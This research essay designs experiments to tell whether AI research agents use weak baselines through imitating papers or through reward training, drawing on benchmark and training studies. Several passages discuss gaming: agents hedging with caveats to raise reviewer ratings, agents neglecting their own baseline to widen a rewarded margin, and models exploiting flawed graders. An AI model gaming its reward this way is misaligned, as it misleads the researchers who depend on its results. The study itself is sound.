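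In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents mostly responded to reviewers by adding caveats to their existing findings, rather than by redesigning the research or framing the results more positively. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later noticed, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper over dozens of rounds of revision.

That study didn't train the agents on the reviews, so they already had this tendency. Rewarding them for the reviewer's rating could strengthen it, because a caveat takes a minute to write and a new experiment can take days. If each caveat raised the rating even slightly, a model could learn to hedge everything without fixing a weak baseline.

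## Designing an experiment that separates imitation from reward

Neither the studies of training text nor the studies of reward measured how the trained model treats its own baseline. An experiment that varied both the text and the reward could measure this, but it would require training many models. Comparing existing models costs much less and can at least show at which stage of training a habit appears.

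### Comparing models before and after post-training

A base model and the chat model built from it share the same pretraining, so a difference between them must come from post-training or from the way they take the test. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, used such pairs to study forecasts. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. The score for each scenario is

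skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Fourteen of 16 models had positive scores, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic, and the other two (Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had negative scores, which they call pessimistic.

The labels don't fit the formula well. If success and failure are equally likely, a model that answers 70% for success and 30% for failure is optimistic, but its skew is 0. A model that answers 60% to both questions has a skew of +20 without favoring either outcome. The score measures whether a model overestimates the probability of whichever outcome the question names. Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as optimistic at +6.1, even though its average answer was higher for failure (about 56%) than for success (about 50%). The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether a model predicts that its own method will win, but its way of comparing models would also work for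 research habits.

Differences between models accounted for 35.3% of the variance in skew, differences between scenarios for 24.2%, and the subject area, such as health or business, for 3.7%. If weak baselines followed the same pattern, an agent's choice of baselines would depend much more on its model than on its subfield. The agents that Zhang and colleagues audited also varied within one scaffold, where the share of papers that didn't match their records ranged from 5% to 77%. But models from different companies differ in both pretraining and post-training, so a large effect of the model doesn't show which stage is responsible.

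The eleven pairs of base and chat models are more informative about that. Cho and Koshiyama call the change within each pair the alignment effect.

| Model family | Pairs | Change in skew from base to chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

They conclude that post-training sets the sign of the bias, but the score changed sign in only six of the eleven pairs, and one of those six ended at −0.1. Post-training did shift every Qwen model down and every Llama model up, so it is safer to conclude that it can push the same tendency in opposite directions, depending on who does it. The pairs can't show which part of post-training was responsible, because chat models learn from example answers as well as from preferences or rewards. A similar comparison for weak baselines would have the same problem, since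 a habit learned from example answers would still be imitation.

The test format can also create a false difference between base and post-trained models. The Mistral base model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time, and the two largest Llama base models about 60% of the time. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examined this problem for a different habit, abandoning a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." When every model was tested in chat format, post-training seemed to add the habit in four of six cases. In plain text, which base models read more easily, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four. Most of the base models had rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Training one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints, was enough to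 make the habit appear in chat format.

A base model asked in a chat for a new method may likewise write a paper too muddled to show whether the model neglects baselines. Having it continue the opening of a paper, as in the earlier check, avoids that problem, although the model still can't run a long experiment. It should write many continuations, because a behavior can be rare in a base model without being absent. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier work in which base models often caught up with their reward-trained versions when given many attempts at each problem.

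Researchers disagree about how much of a habit exists before post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found traces of similar habits in models' internal activity that were three to five times stronger after alignment than before. That study and the one by Gupta and colleagues both found some sign of such habits in base models, but they differ widely on how much post-training contributes.

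Public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each training stage, allow a finer comparison. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang et al., 2026) tested four checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B on 4,442 open questions, such as one asking for a random butterfly. The base model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time on 17.8% of the questions. That share rose to 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

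Vo and colleagues then put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The share of questions with a favorite answer that persisted across these rewordings rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% over all the stages, while the share with one that didn't persist rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. A stage-by-stage test of weak baselines should therefore word its request for a new method in many different ways. With only one prompt, growing sensitivity to its wording could be mistaken for a growing habit of choosing weak baselines.

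### Swapping the example answers

Comparing paired models or checkpoints holds pretraining fixed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) also varied pretraining in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the collections of example answers normally used to finetune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each base model on each collection three times with different random seeds, which gave twelve models. They measured 32 cognitive biases in every model, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question.

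Models trained on the same example answers should have similar bias scores if the biases came from those answers, whereas models with the same base should have similar scores if the biases came from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues tested this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when models are much closer to their own group than to the other and near 0 when the groups overlap. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by example answers gave 0.028, and grouping them randomly gave 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

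Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly shapes these biases, but a score of 0.104 means the groups still overlap heavily. On a finer measure, which kept a separate score for each scenario, both the base model (0.066) and the example answers (0.034) had significant effects. Itzhak and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited what the example answers could change.

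A base model can show almost no sign of a habit when tested and still influence whether the finished model develops it. On the researchers' measure of how far prior beliefs distort logical judgments, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After each was trained on its usual collection of example answers, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the collections, most models' scores kept the direction associated with their base model.

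Researchers could repeat Itzhak and colleagues' swap with example answers written for research agents and count how often the models use weak baselines. If the rates followed the base model, published papers would be a more plausible source. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and ability as well as pretraining data, so the swap can't isolate the effect of the papers. If the rates followed the example answers, the models could still be imitating those answers. Testing the reward explanation would require adding reward training, which Itzhak and colleagues didn't use.

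### Crossing two sets of papers with two rewards

To separate the causes, researchers would need to train models on two sets of papers and give each set of models two different rewards. The ordinary set would contain papers in their usual proportions. The reweighted set would repeat papers that have strong baselines or clearly report null results. If a fifth of papers qualify, showing each of those four times raises their share of the reading to half:

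(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 0.5.

Repetition might itself change a model, so the ordinary set should repeat a random fifth of its papers four times, matched to the others by subfield and year. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) includes a similar control. Models developed new strategies under later reinforcement learning when their pretraining text chained a basic solution step together, but not when the step appeared about as often without the chaining. Without that comparison, the researchers could have credited the step's frequency instead of the chaining.

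After pretraining, every model would be trained on the same few hundred example answers on everyday subjects so that it can follow requests. Every reinforcement learning run would then use the same research tasks, because the mix of tasks can also change behavior. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models ended up using a style of reasoning about as often as the training problems called for it.

Half the models would earn a reward for improving on a baseline that they run themselves, and the other half for improving on a fixed baseline that the researchers measured beforehand. A reviewer's rating, the other reward discussed earlier, would confound the comparison, because a reviewing model has also learned from papers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares models that score other models' answers. When scoring answers to a question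 about the greatest thing ever, a model built on Llama gave its top scores to variations of "freedom" and one built on Gemma to variations of "love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. A learned reward can therefore introduce imitation into the half of the experiment that should exclude it.

Both groups would have to run a baseline with a separate compute allowance. Otherwise, an agent with the fixed-baseline reward could still increase its reward by using the baseline's compute for its own method.

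A model small enough to pretrain many times can't carry out a research project lasting days, but it could divide 20 training runs between a new method and a standard one on a small dataset. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a weak baseline, such as one that gets fewer than five runs. The final test would use new tasks, a neutral prompt and no selection among runs.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) carried out about half of this design. They pretrained small models from scratch on different mixtures of mathematical text, then rewarded them for correct answers. The datasets in each mixture used recognizably different solution formats, and reinforcement learning usually made a model settle on one. Before reinforcement learning, one model wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in the format of another, TinyGSM.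 Afterward, it wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM format.

When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model's initial mix of output formats changed little. During training with the reward, however, the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format instead, and its accuracy fell. Models with a billion parameters also settled on a different format from 150-million-parameter models trained on the same mixture, so a result from small models might not hold for large ones.

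### Reading the four results

Suppose that the agents had weak baselines in these shares of their test runs. The numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary papers | Reweighted papers | Effect of the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for improvement over the agent's own baseline | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Reward for improvement over a fixed baseline | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
| Effect of the reward | 25 points | 40 points | |

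Averaged over the two rewards, ordinary papers raise the rate of weak baselines by (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points. Averaged over the two sets of papers, the own-baseline reward raises it by (25 + 40) / 2 = 32.5 points. The *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of the papers changes with the reward:

(60 − 50) − (35 − 10) = −15 points.

Subtracting one reward effect from the other gives the same answer, 25 − 40 = −15. If the two causes didn't interact, each would add the same number of points with or without the other. Here, the own-baseline reward restores much of the habit that better papers had removed.

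Rewarding improvement over the agent's own baseline can hide imitation. A company using that reward might try the reweighted papers, see weak baselines fall from 60% to 50% of runs and decide that the papers hardly matter. With 100 runs for each set of papers, it would have only about a 30% chance of finding that drop statistically significant. Under the fixed-baseline reward, the same change in papers removes more than two-thirds of the weak baselines, and the company would almost certainly detect the effect with 100 runs per set.

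What a model imitates can also hide the effect of reward. If the reweighted papers had produced a model that never neglected a baseline during training, the own-baseline reward would have had no neglect to reinforce. Researchers who used only those papers would then have wrongly concluded that the reward was harmless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes a similar point about flawed graders, which a model can't learn to exploit if it never produces an answer that triggers the flaw. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks depended on pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a few difficult problems and helped less when pretraining had covered them thoroughly.

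Percentages can exaggerate an interaction when rates approach 100%. Suppose a reward multiplied the odds of a weak baseline by 100 for every model. Rates of 35% and 10% would rise to 98% and 92%, shrinking the papers' effect from 25 points to 6 even though the reward changed the odds equally. Researchers should therefore compare the odds as well. In the invented results, ordinary papers multiply the odds of a weak baseline by 4.8 under the fixed-baseline reward but by only 1.5 under the own-baseline reward, so this interaction isn't just a ceiling effect.

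### How many runs and how many models

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. Detecting 60% against 50% takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs per cell (a cell being one combination of papers and reward). Detecting 35% against 10% takes only 40, because the difference is larger and rates near zero vary less. The interaction involves all four rates and takes about 282 runs per cell. Using 385 runs in every cell would cover all three comparisons, for a total of 1,540.

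These figures assume that the runs are independent, but runs by one trained model aren't independent evidence about its training, because two models trained in the same way can behave very differently by chance. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one OLMo checkpoint 16 times on arithmetic problems with random rewards, which contained no information about the right answers. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 points on average. One training run reached 80.0%, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

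Suppose the rate of weak baselines varies between identically trained models with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each cell contained one model with 385 runs, a test that treated the runs as independent would report a significant difference between two cells about 37% of the time even if neither papers nor reward had any effect. More runs by the same models would raise that false-positive rate. With ten separately trained models per cell, each model would need at least 64 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 50%. The experiment would then need 40 models, so they would have to be small.

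Mao and colleagues' results also suggest adding a group of models trained with random rewards. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's existing tendencies even when the reward carries no information. If random rewards raised the rate of weak baselines as much as the own-baseline reward did, the incentive wouldn't be the cause. This group should include more than one kind of base model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards greatly improved one Qwen model's mathematics score, while Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

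### Cheaper tests

Imitation predicts that the shortfall described earlier will be larger in subfields where more published papers have weak baselines. Comparing subfields to test this requires no training. Some subfields are harder than others, but using the shortfall accounts for much of that difference, because where good baselines are hard to build, both the baseline in the agent's paper and the one it builds on request should be weaker. The test needs many subfields. With 13, the number of topics that Zhang and colleagues used, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant.

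Another test varies whether the agent's own baseline affects its score. In half the runs, researchers would tell the agent that its method will be scored by its improvement over that baseline. In the other half, they would say that an outside team will compare the method with a hidden baseline. Every run would require a baseline in the paper and provide the same amount of separate compute for it. A model that has learned to widen its margin should neglect its baseline less in the second group, whereas a model that copies the usual form of a paper should behave the same in both.

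A difference between the groups wouldn't prove that reward training caused it, because mentioning a margin could make any model aim for one. If the test is run on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and only the later one responds to the change in scoring, reward training is the more likely cause. If neither responds, reward could still be responsible, since a behavior that training rewarded may persist after the reward is gone.

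Researchers can also try to trace a habit to particular training examples. Vo and colleagues tried this for 1,590 questions on which Olmo had a favorite answer. They searched Olmo's 2.15 million example conversations for requests that shared the question's key words and had a short reply containing that answer, then checked every match by hand. They could trace the favorite answer to examples for only a small fraction of the questions.

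Word searches can't identify weak baselines, so researchers would first need a classifier that grades the comparisons in the training examples, and they would have to check a sample of its grades by hand. Finding examples with weak baselines would not show that they caused the model's habit. To test that, the researchers would retrain the model with those examples removed, retrain another copy with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, and compare the two. Doing this with post-training examples takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

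A simpler form of tracing is to check whether an agent and its base model favor the same baseline. Vo and colleagues reworded questions for Olmo and found that the more consistently it kept a favorite answer, the more often that answer matched the base model's favorite. Agreement rose from 21% for the least persistent answers to 62% for the most persistent. If an agent keeps comparing its methods with the same outdated optimizer, researchers could have its base model complete "We compare our method with" a few hundred times. If that optimizer is also the most common completion, the agent's choice probably comes from pretraining. The test wouldn't explain why the agent tunes the optimizer badly.

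### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause at work.

| Test | If the model imitates papers | If reward training is the cause | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare checkpoints from each stage | The base model already names weak baselines | The rate rises mainly during reinforcement learning | Chat format can hide a habit in the base model |
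| Swap example answers between base models | The rate follows the base model | The swap has no effect if reward training is the same | The base models may differ in skill, and example answers can contain the habit |
| Compare subfields | The shortfall is larger where papers have weaker baselines | The shortfall is similar wherever the reward was | Developers may have used different rewards in different subfields |
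| Make the baseline irrelevant to the score | Little changes | The agent neglects the baseline less | The prompt may suggest chasing a margin, or a rewarded habit may persist |
| Remove training examples with weak baselines | The rate falls | The rate stays about the same | Similar examples may remain elsewhere in the data |
| Cross two sets of papers with two rewards | Reweighted papers lower the rate under both rewards | A fixed baseline lowers the rate with both sets of papers | One cause can hide the other, and too few trained models can produce a false difference |

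Some of these tests can mislead for the same reason, so agreement between them may be weak evidence. A base model that names only weak baselines may not know any better ones. In that case, swapping the example answers would also show the rate following the base model. Agreement between the subfield comparison and the test that removes training examples would be more convincing, because a lack of skill is unlikely to produce both results.
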